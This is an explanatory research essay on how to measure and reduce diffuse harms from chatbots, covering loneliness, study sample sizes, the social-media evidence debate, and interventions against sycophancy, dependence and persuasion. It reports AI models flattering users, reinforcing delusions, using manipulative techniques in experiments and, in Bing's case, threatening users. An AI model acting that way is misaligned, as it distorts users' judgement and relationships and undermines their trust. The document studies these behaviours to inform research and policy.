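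Rose's *prevention paradox* follows from this. A measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part. For example, most people who cut down on salt would never have had a stroke anyway.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users. One million of them talk to it for hours a day, and 2% of these heavy users (20,000 people) become seriously isolated as a result. The other 99 million use it lightly, and 0.1% of them (99,000 people) become seriously isolated. A programme that helped only heavy users would miss more than four fifths of the people affected, even though each heavy user is at greater risk.

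The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the risk for light users were 0.01%, there would be 9,900 cases among them, and most cases would be among heavy users. Researchers have not measured either risk. Zhao and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think that the effects extend beyond people who use AI for companionship, but it measured the average change in loneliness, not the number of people who are isolated.

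The same arithmetic can turn a low rate into an alarming number. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives

*100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 flagged conversations a day*

Sharma and colleagues make this calculation with their own rate for severe distortion of beliefs and get about 76,000. Both figures are estimates of flagged conversations, not of people harmed, and some flags will be wrong. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce about 50,000 false flags a day, half of the larger figure. One person may account for several flagged conversations, and many people who receive bad advice ignore it. Some would have picked up the same belief from a website or a friend anyway.

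The table carries two sets of guesses through these steps. All the percentages are invented, and neither set is absurd.

| | Cautious guesses | Pessimistic guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations in a day | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Correct flags | 50%, or 50,000 | 90%, or 90,000 |
| People involved | 10,000, at 5 conversations each | 60,000, at 1.5 conversations each |
| People misled | 5%, or 500 | 50%, or 30,000 |
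| People misled only because of the chatbot | 50%, or 250 | 90%, or 27,000 |

The two results differ by a factor of more than 100, although both start from the same 100,000 conversations. Multiplying a daily figure by 365 doesn't give a yearly one, because many of the same people will come back the next day.

Counts of flagged conversations can also underestimate harm. They leave out people like the student, whose conversations are all unremarkable, and the classmates she no longer asks for help, who may never have used the chatbot.

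## Whether small, widespread effects can be measured in time

Nobody has counted the people whose year with a chatbot went like the student's. A funder can pay researchers to do this if it is possible, but if it isn't, people who favour resilience will never have the evidence that sceptics ask for.

Much of the harm could be measured but hasn't been. A university could ask its first-year students every term how often they see their friends and how often they talk to a chatbot, which would need no new science. Finding out whether chatbots caused a change is much harder, especially when the change is small and people need the answer in time to act on it.

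### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users in long conversations | How a chatbot's replies change over many exchanges | Nobody's life changes |
| Randomised trials lasting weeks | Whether a change in AI use causes a change in people | Misses slow and rare harms |
| Staggered product releases | Whether people changed once a feature reached them | Something else may have changed at the same time |
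| Privacy-preserving analysis of logs | How often a pattern occurs in ordinary use | Doesn't cover what people do after closing the app |
| Population panels | Which change came first in the same people | A third factor may explain both changes |
| Incident reports | That a kind of harm occurs | Can't show how common it is |

Simulation is the fastest of these methods. In a weekend, a developer could simulate a year of a student's daily conversations with a chatbot and check whether the chatbot deferred to her more by the end. But the simulation wouldn't show whether a real student would lose friends. Trials with real people can measure such effects on individuals. *Critical human-AI use scenarios and interaction modes for societal impact evaluations* acknowledges that it is hard to generalise from individuals to society, but defends these studies because they can guide practical measures,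 such as how to label AI-generated content.

Staggered releases can show effects on whole populations. Suppose a developer gives its chatbot a long-term memory in Ireland in January and in Portugal in July. Between December and June, the share of students who see friends most days falls from 60% to 56% in Ireland and from 58% to 57% in Portugal. The estimated effect of the memory is

*(56 − 60) − (57 − 58) = −3 percentage points*

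Economists call this method *difference in differences*. It accounts for lasting differences between the countries and for changes that affect both, such as the end of winter. It gives the wrong answer if something else changed in only one country, for example if Irish rents rose sharply.

Facebook reached American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, and a later study found that symptoms of mental illness increased soon after it arrived on a campus. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites this study along with others on the spread of fast internet connections. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States linked faster internet to worse mental health. Another American study found the opposite, which the researchers thought was mainly because broadband had improved local economies. A chatbot's memory feature released in stages would be easier to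 study than broadband, because it is unlikely to affect local economies.

A company can analyse logs without exposing users by having a model read the conversations and show researchers only counts and summaries. The study of disempowerment on Claude.ai used models this way. If volunteers let researchers link their logs to regular questionnaires, the researchers could connect what the chatbot wrote with what happened to the volunteers.

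*Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a panel study that questioned the same group of more than 11,000 American adolescents repeatedly over five years. Compulsive social media use and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls, but there was no such cycle for anxiety. A single survey could not have distinguished these patterns.

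Incident reports help researchers notice a harm that nobody thought to look for. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* recommends involving affected people in research as a warning system, partly because they lose trust in scientists who only tell them to wait for more evidence. But a thousand reports of dependence could come from a thousand users in trouble or from people prompted to write in by one popular news story.

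### How many people a study needs

The smaller an effect, the more people researchers need to distinguish it from chance. For a trial with two equal groups,

*people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²*

Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test. The 0.84 comes from 80% *power*, which means researchers would detect a real effect of size *d* in 80% of such trials.

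Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2 requires 400 people in each group. Detecting an effect a tenth as large, *d* = 0.02, requires 100 times as many, or 40,000 per group. A change of one percentage point in a share near 50% also requires 40,000 per group. When half the population answers yes to a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is 0.5, so one point is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 standard deviations.

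An effect of 0.02 would be too small to notice in any one person, but it could still matter. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve, and people more than two standard deviations above the average are severely lonely. If chatbots raised everyone's score by 0.02 standard deviations, the severely lonely share would rise from about 2.28% to 2.39%. Among 100 million users, that is about 110,000 more people. This assumes that everyone's score rises equally, which nobody has established.

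Surveys of this size already exist. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) includes an analysis of survey answers from more than 270,000 pupils in 47 countries about social media and life satisfaction. A trial costs more per person than a survey, but at a hypothetical $50 each, 80,000 participants would cost $4 million, well within the $10 million grant.

A trial meant to show that a product is safe may need to be even larger. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose 95% power for studies of whether AI helps people do serious harm, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. This raises the 16 in the formula to about 26, so an effect of 0.02 would need about 65,000 people per group. They also object to treating a non-significant result as proof of safety. Researchers should decide beforehand how large an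 effect counts as negligible, and claim safety only if they can rule out anything larger.

Measuring people more than once reduces the number needed, because much of the variation in loneliness consists of lasting differences between people. If researchers measure everyone before the trial and adjust for those scores, they can multiply the sample by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between a person's scores at two times. With *r* = 0.7, the 40,000 falls to 20,400. With *k* measurements afterwards instead of one, the multiplier becomes

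*(1 + (k − 1)r) / k − r²*

Four later measurements give 0.775 − 0.49 = 0.285, or 11,400 people per group. This assumes that the correlation between scores is the same for any two measurement times and that the effect stays constant. Each additional measurement helps less than the one before, and even an unlimited number would still require about 8,400 people per group.

### What a larger sample cannot fix

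A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct a misleading comparison. Once nearly everyone uses a technology, the few who don't are unusual, so researchers often ask users to stop instead of comparing them with non-users. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, point out that stopping may not reverse the effects of starting. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo gave it up for a week, they would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing.

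An experiment on X found this kind of asymmetry. Switching people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one affected them, but switching people in the other direction did not. If the student gave up her chatbot for two weeks, her old friends might not come back, and a trial would then underestimate the year's effect on her. Children who haven't started using chatbots could still provide a baseline, but only if somebody surveys them first.

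Effects also pass between people. In a nationwide Facebook experiment, users saw a message showing how many others had voted. It produced 60,000 extra votes among those who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. A researcher who compared only individuals who had and hadn't seen the message would have missed most of the effect. The same could happen with loneliness. If half of a group of friends gave up chatbots and started calling the other half, both halves would become less lonely, and comparing them would show little difference.

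Some harms may exist only because other people use a product. Haidt and Rausch describe a study in which college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month. When asked to suppose that most others on their campus would give it up too, they would, on average, have paid to give it up. A trial that removes one student from the app can't detect what she would gain if everybody left.

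Researchers can deal with this by randomly assigning whole schools, but they then need many more people, because pupils at the same school resemble each other. The sample has to grow by a factor of

*1 + (m − 1)ρ*

where *m* is the number of pupils per school and *ρ* is the correlation between schoolmates' scores. With 500 pupils per school and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 11. An effect of 0.02 would then need about 880 schools in each group, which is hardly practical. An effect of 0.1 would need about 35. If people influence each other as much as they did in the voting experiment, the effect on a whole school could be several times the effect on one pupil and therefore easier to detect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention that group-level trials on social media and teenagers' mental health are under way.

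Other outcomes take a long time to appear. Smokers who quit become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial might suggest that smoking is good for them. Experiments on social media have produced a similar pattern. In one reanalysis that Haidt and Rausch cite, breaks shorter than a week worsened people's mental health (*d* = −0.175), while longer breaks improved it (*d* = 0.156). Researchers can't shorten a ten-year study of whether children who grow up with chatbots make friends less easily.

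The models would be obsolete by the end of such a study. Suppose a trial takes three months to set up, a year to run and three months to analyse, and the developer replaces its model every four months. Participants would use three models during the year, and even the last would already have been replaced when the results came out. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier human trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to effects on people. Researchers could then estimate each new model's effects from its scores, and reserve human trials for spot checks and for models with worrying predicted effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose studying particular features rather than a technology as a whole. For example, a finding that late-night reminders make users sleep less could still apply after the model had been replaced many times.

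Companies hold much of the data, and some have run the experiments that outsiders would like to run. In 2020, Meta asked a random group of users to leave Facebook for a week. According to Meta's summary, which Haidt and Rausch quote, these users "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness, and social comparison". The company stopped the work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by negative media coverage. The objection could be right, since participants knew they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel better. But the public learned of the experiment only in November 2025, through a lawsuit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that social media companies have long been able to assign whole networks of users when they test product features. Academic studies with Meta still assigned individuals.

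The remaining problem may have no technical solution. If a year with the chatbot has changed what the student wants from a friendship, she may be satisfied in May with a social life that would have dismayed her in September. Researchers could ask her in September what she hopes for and check in May whether she got it. They could also measure how much time she spends with friends. But they couldn't tell from the data how much time is enough or which of her two standards to use, because people also change their minds for good reasons. *Troubling taxonomies in GenAI evaluation* argues more generally that evaluations have built-in limits, because AI's effects on society depend on their setting and can't all be placed on one scale.

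Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect most of these problems to make estimates too small, so a study may find no effect when there is one. This is plausible for trials in which people stop using something or influence each other. But explaining away every null result this way makes the claim of harm impossible to disprove. They also recommend combining methods that go wrong for different reasons, which is a better response. If a trial, a staggered release and a panel all find the same effect, separate errors are less likely to explain all three results.

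### The social media precedent

Research on social media and adolescent mental health has faced most of these problems, and after two decades researchers still disagree. A committee of the American National Academies reviewed the literature and found that published research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level (*Highlights for Social Media and Adolescent Health*, 2023).

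In 2025, a panel of more than 120 researchers assessed 26 claims about smartphones and social media. In *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media*, Capraro, Globig and colleagues report that over 90% accepted that heavy use can cause sleep problems. The panel agreed only that attention problems and behavioural addiction are correlated with use. It judged the evidence for age limits and school phone bans to be preliminary.

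Even this consensus was disputed. The organisers took the claims from *The Anxious Generation*, a book by Jonathan Haidt, the best-known critic of social media. *Consensus* (2025), a blog post about the panel, notes that several respected researchers seem to have stayed out or dropped out, at least two of them because they didn't trust the process.

Haidt and Rausch separate two claims that people often confuse. They argue that social media is unsafe for a teenager who uses it for hours a day, and that its spread caused much of the rise in teenage depression during the 2010s. They acknowledge that the second claim is harder to settle. Their evidence includes an analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, in which cutting back on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations.

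These trials averaged about 173 people, or roughly 87 per group. A trial needs about 440 people per group to detect an effect of 0.19 reliably, so most of them were too small to do this individually, which helps explain why their results seemed to conflict. Pooling them helps, but it also mixes different kinds of trial, and researchers disagree about which ones to include. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 studies and got an effect of 0.088, with a confidence interval that included zero.

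New experiments have not settled the argument. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports four experiments with more than 870 young adults. Researchers told some of them to limit social media to half an hour or an hour a day, but this did not improve their mental health. Most participants exceeded their limits, so this is good evidence against giving people such instructions but weaker evidence about the effects of actually cutting back. Even a comparison of two equal groups combining all four experiments could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.19 standard deviations or more.

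The two sides also interpret similar numbers differently. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*, a commentary on the larger report of that name, puts the harm in the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges at 0.09 standard deviations. Many scholars would call that trivial, while others reply that a small effect on millions of young people is a substantial harm overall. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, argues that time on social media barely predicts young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) likewise describes the alarm about social media as a moral panic based on weak research.

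Helliwell and colleagues conclude that heavy users are at risk, especially in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, and that heavy use explains an important part, but not all, of the decline in young people's well-being there. Expert reviews don't resolve the matter either. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent reports on the subject and found that the reports shared less than 1% of their sources.

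Governments and courts have acted anyway. In December 2025, Australia raised the minimum age for ten platforms from 13 to 16, and other countries have planned or adopted similar limits. A jury has found Meta and Google liable for harm. Ferguson notes that French courts have since struck down a ban there, and he argues that the jury decisions have no basis in good science.

If research on AI follows the same pattern, the general question of whether chatbots harm people will still be open in the 2040s. Narrower questions may be answered much sooner, as the effect on sleep was. Even good studies can come late. Facebook's arrival at colleges was an excellent natural experiment, but the research on it appeared in 2022, at least 16 years later. The researchers Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias warn, according to the University of Cambridge, that science on digital harms, including those of AI, is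 stuck in a "failing cycle" too slow to hold companies to account. A funder could shorten the delay by paying for baseline surveys now and arranging access to data before each release.

### How much evidence is enough

While researchers disagree, somebody has to decide whether to act. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments need to base AI policy on evidence and that this won't happen by itself.

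Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting leads governments to neglect some risks. The available evidence is a biased sample of the problems, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to study. It is fairly easy to train a model not to insult a group of people, and much harder to find the subtler prejudices that remain in how it describes them. A harm like the student's is hard to measure, and the records belong to a company.

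They add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco and of pollution that caused acid rain and climate change. They also criticise an earlier article on evidence-based AI policy, which shares many authors with Bommasani's, because five of its 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read that article more sceptically, but they don't make its argument wrong.

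The opposing worry is that a low standard of evidence would justify acting on any fear. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* disputes this view, but describes its supporters as thinking that early precautions are often unscientific and could block AI's benefits. Ferguson gives the example of violent video games, which most studies seemed to link to aggression until better-designed studies failed to find the effect. The tobacco comparison can't settle how much evidence to require, because the early warnings about tobacco were right, while those about video games were, on Ferguson's account, wrong.

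Haidt and Rausch borrow their standard from the courts. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Civil courts ask only which side is more probably right, because neither mistake is consistently worse. A simple rule expresses the same idea. Let *p* be the probability that a harm is real, *M* the cost of missing a real harm, and *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting is better on average if

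*p > F / (F + M)*

If missing a real harm and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the civil standard. If missing a real harm is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to use the civil standard, but they also say that missing the harm would be catastrophic and that a false alarm would do only modest damage. By their own reasoning, the threshold should be well below 50%. Ferguson would consider a false alarm much worse than they do, because he sees government interference with online speech as a serious harm in itself.

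The rule also shows why sceptics are worried. Anyone who claims that a harm would be a million times worse than a false alarm needs only a one-in-a-million chance that the harm is real to justify acting, and no study could rule that out. So claims about how bad the harm and the false alarm would be need evidence too.

Casper and colleagues suggest a way to regulate on weaker evidence without acting on every fear. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how developers work, for instance by making them report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. With process regulation, a false alarm results in some paperwork, and the reports provide evidence for later decisions. They list 15 process measures, including whistleblower protections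 and regular reports on how people use a system and with what effects. By their count, Britain had adopted only one of the 15 as of February 2025, a national AI institute.

Companies might object that the information could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. A more serious weakness for studying diffuse harms is that none of the 15 measures would require a company to release features in random order or let outside researchers link logs to surveys. Without such access, researchers could have many documents and still be unable to estimate well how chatbots affect friendships.

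The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The article that Casper and colleagues criticise applies its high standard of evidence only to "highly committal policy", and Casper and colleagues would also ask for more evidence before a ban than before a reporting rule. By that reasoning, the student's university needs very little evidence to start asking students each term about chatbots and friends, but much more to ban chatbots from its halls of residence.

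## Changing the model compared with preparing people

Suppose the student's university asks its questions and finds that heavy chatbot users are drifting away from their friends. It could press the developer to make the chatbot less flattering, teach students to question it, or change the setting in which they use it, for example by adding reminders to take a break. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but usually separately, on different people and with different outcomes.

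### Sycophancy and delusion

Developers can train a model to flatter less. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes one method. Researchers write each question in two versions, one plain and one in which the user says she likes a wrong answer. They record the model's answer to the plain version and train it to answer the other version the same way. Then they count how often the model picks the answer the user likes on a separate set of questions and check that it still answers plain questions as accurately as before.

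Advice about a quarrel can't be checked against a correct answer, so Anthropic trained for it differently. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Sycophancy was twice as common when the user pushed back. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial relationship dilemmas that included such pushback, had the model answer each one twice, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. The test was hard because the model had to continue real conversations in which an earlier version had already been sycophantic. But much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement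 came from this training.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, also found a large improvement in OpenAI's models. GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app reinforced delusions about a third as strongly as GPT-4o and escalated them about a sixth as strongly. The difference appeared mainly in the second half of the conversations, so a short test would have missed most of it.

These are all changes in replies, but Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) measured effects on people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point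 scale, *d* = 0.20), though they spent just as much time with others. The researchers had told the sycophantic version to agree actively, so replacing an ordinary chatbot with a neutral one would probably help less.

Warning people about sycophancy has done little to reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a version adding that this can damage relationships. Both banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but neither detectably changed how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*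 (2025) had earlier found, in two experiments with 1,604 people, that a chatbot's sycophancy reduced people's willingness to repair a conflict. Changing the model therefore seems to affect this willingness more than adding a banner does, although this compares separate experiments.

People may get less sycophantic answers by changing how they ask. UK AISI's *Ask Don't Tell* compared questions like "Is my flatmate being unreasonable?" with statements of the same view. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, and statements scored 24 percentage points higher. The student could learn to ask questions, or the app could rewrite her statements as questions before answering. Rewriting them reduced sycophancy more than instructing the model not to be sycophantic. The test used single artificial messages and didn't examine whether real users would keep up the habit.

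### Emotional dependence

OpenAI measured its October 2025 update in three ways. In real use, replies to users who seemed too attached to ChatGPT broke company policy about 80% less often. In the automated test described earlier, compliance rose from about 50% to 97%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies, though OpenAI reports that they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the areas they rated. The clinicians were the most independent judges and reported the smallest improvement, but the three figures aren't strictly comparable because the clinicians' baseline was an older model.

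The three-week trial gives some idea of how better replies might affect users. People who used the neutral chatbot kept a stronger preference for taking personal problems to friends and family rather than to AI than people who used the sycophantic one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

On the human side, the banners about sycophancy made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again (*d* = −0.11 to −0.15), but this was only an intention stated right after one conversation. There is better evidence for taking a break from AI. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks were still slightly less lonely two weeks after they started using it again.

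Most product rules meant to prevent dependence have no published evaluation. OpenAI added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, but its announcement gives no figures on whether people take them. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to confirm that they are at least 18 and looks for signs in conversations that they aren't, but it hasn't said how many younger users get through. The age limit wouldn't help the student, since she is at university.

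### Persuasion

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this idea just before the rule took effect, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The researchers chose issues on which AI had persuaded people before.

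| What participants saw | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The first label failed because it gave people no new information. Even without it, at least 98% knew they had talked to an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also found that labels did not make written messages less persuasive in an experiment with 1,601 Americans.

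Revealing the chatbot's purpose halved the effect, about as much as Orchinik and Rand's general warning had. In one of their experiments, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take gave no detectable extra protection. A general warning has a practical advantage, because a school or newspaper can give it without relying on the campaign to disclose the chatbot's purpose honestly.

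Both measures might also make people less receptive to good arguments. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions rated it about five points colder and thought less of the campaign's methods. A health agency that disclosed its purpose might lose support in the same way. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in AI generally, but they didn't test whether people still accepted accurate corrections.

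Another approach is *inoculation*, which exposes people to a weak dose of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire in 1961 and describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation made people better at judging information without making them distrust everything. Most of this evidence concerns posts and videos rather than conversations.

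Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested briefings and warnings with 150 participants, who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative techniques, including flattery and favouring particular brands. Without help, people followed 71.7% of its slanted recommendations. Briefing them beforehand made no significant difference, but warning them when the chatbot used a technique reduced the figure to 53.7%. Yet 80% of participants never marked any reply as manipulative, so the warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. Each group had only about 30 people, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone builds a product based on it.

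A developer can also train its own models not to persuade covertly. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline replies on election integrity than Opus 4.8. Such training doesn't restrain a campaign that runs its own model. Commercial chatbots may not be the main danger, because eight weeks of covert argument barely moved the voters whom Velez and colleagues studied. They conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and open persuasion would be easier to regulate.

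### Overreliance at work

A model can make its mistakes easier to catch. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers when the AI expresses uncertainty, though the effect depends on the wording. Citing sources helped people accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones, while explanations made them trust both more.

Employers can change the procedure instead. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes someone think before accepting an answer, such as writing down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that such steps reduce overreliance but people tend to find the most effective ones frustrating. However, Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three versions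 of such a step failed to reduce the AI's influence. In their own experiment, making people write a response to each warning had no detectable benefit over the warning alone.

The strongest result for changing the setting comes from the Turkish high school described earlier. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers avoided the 17% loss in the exam. Both chatbots used the same underlying model.

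Evidence on teaching people is limited, despite the number of courses. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that evaluations of AI training for educators mostly use self-reports, interviews or tests of knowledge. Clerc and colleagues give a reason to distrust the self-reports, since what their pupils said about their own skills didn't reliably predict what they did.

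Pupils who attended the workshop accepted fewer of the poor suggestions and almost as many of the good ones (74%, compared with 79% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance). But more suspicion isn't always better. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students got the answer wrong in 46 cases after ignoring a correct suggestion and in 13 after following an incorrect one. Teaching those students to trust AI less might have lowered their marks.

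### The results together

| Harm and approach | Effect | Length of evidence | Reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy:** train the model | Half as much in relationship advice | One model to the next | All users of that model | Unpublished |
| **Sycophancy:** warning banner | None detected on judgement | One conversation | Anyone who sees it | Very low |
| **Sycophancy:** app turns statements into questions | Substantial reduction | Single messages | All users of the app | Sometimes a second model |
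| **Dependence:** train the model | 42% fewer poor replies, according to clinicians | One update | All users of that model | Unpublished |
| **Dependence:** two weeks without AI | Slightly less loneliness | Two weeks afterwards | Willing users | Loss of a useful tool |
| **Dependence:** break reminders, age limits | Unknown | None | All users of the app | Unpublished |
| **Persuasion:** general warning | About half the effect | One conversation | Anyone who reads it | Very low |
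| **Persuasion:** "AI-generated" label | None detected | One conversation | All chatbots under the rule | Very low |
| **Persuasion:** disclosure of purpose | About half the effect | One conversation | Users of honest operators | Harsher views of the sender |
| **Overreliance:** workshop | Poor suggestions accepted 52% of the time, not 67% | Two days | One class at a time | Two hours of lessons |
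| **Overreliance:** hints instead of answers | No exam loss, instead of 17% | One exam | Pupils with that version | Teachers' preparation |

The effects are in different units, so the table can't rank the approaches. But it is evidence against telling people that they are talking to an AI, which is a cheap and popular policy.

### How quickly preparation fades

A change to a model lasts until the developer replaces the model, but people forget what they learn. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reviews misinformation research in which the benefit of fact-checks was still detectable after two weeks and the benefit of inoculation lasted for weeks. It also reports that the effects of every approach, including education, decay.

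Suppose a workshop reduces acceptance of bad suggestions by 15 percentage points, and this benefit halves every month. The average reduction over a nine-month school year is then 2.4 points. Repeating the workshop every month would raise the average to about 11 points if each repeat fully restored the effect, but it would cost nine times as much. Repeating an on-screen warning is much cheaper, but people stop noticing warnings they see often. Varying the warning's appearance slows this.

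Protection that fades is less of a problem when the harm fades too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of AI's effect on attitudes had gone after 5 to 10 months. A warning just before an election might therefore need to work for only a few weeks, while the student would need protection all year.

### Why developers may not change the model

Many people like being flattered. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without telling them which was which. When asked which one they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Users are also unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happens, according to research that *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reviews, so they may not complain.

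Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more. In a test that began from older conversations, some of them sycophantic, Haiku changed course appropriately 37% of the time. But testing showed that users could find the pushback excessive, so Anthropic reduced it in the larger Opus 4.5. Opus changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, though it did very well on another sycophancy test.

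User ratings could make sycophancy worse, since people often approve of replies that distort their judgement, but they may not be its main source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined models with a published version from every stage of training. Sycophancy arose mostly while the models were learning from large amounts of text and then from example conversations, before any training on people's preferences. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models trained only on text rarely abandoned a correct answer when challenged, but that every version with later training did. A company that stopped using ratings would therefore still have sycophancy to remove.

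There is also evidence that the market doesn't reward ever more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving. Participants found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They also found no trend towards more sycophancy among 102 other models from 17 companies. These results are compatible with the 54.6% if people like roughly the amount of sycophancy they already get, in which case companies would have little reason to increase or remove it.

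Even a company that fixes its own model can't change anyone else's. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests models on excerpts from users' conversations. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm 70% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-4o, 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, and at most 18% for the open-weight Qwen3.5 models. A user who finds the new ChatGPT too cold can switch to Gemini, Grok or Qwen.

### Whether safer models make people careless

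People sometimes take less care when they feel better protected, which researchers call *risk compensation*. For mistakes at work,

*uncaught errors = errors × share that people miss*

Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong and people miss 40% of these errors, leaving 4 uncaught errors per 100 answers. An update then halves the number of errors, but people relax and miss 60% of those that remain. That leaves 3 uncaught errors per 100 answers, so the update still helps. People would have to miss 80% of the remaining errors to cancel out the improvement.

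But an update may fix common errors without fixing rare, serious ones. If 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong both before and after the update, the same loss of care raises uncaught dangerous errors by half, from 4 to 6 per 10,000 answers. A developer that measured only the overall error rate would see an improvement.

The evidence that this happens with chatbots is indirect. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged information more accurately with an AI's help, but their accuracy without it fell over four weeks. This suggests they were relying on the AI instead of their own judgement. But the experiment didn't compare a safer AI with a less safe one, so it doesn't show that safety itself made people careless.

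Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that people adjust to the AI they have. Their ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's first inclination than against it, but people who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. One explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it. If so, users of a less flattering model might gradually stop discounting, and some of the benefit of reducing flattery would disappear. However, the study looked at investment decisions, and its results may not apply to personal disputes, such as quarrels with a flatmate.

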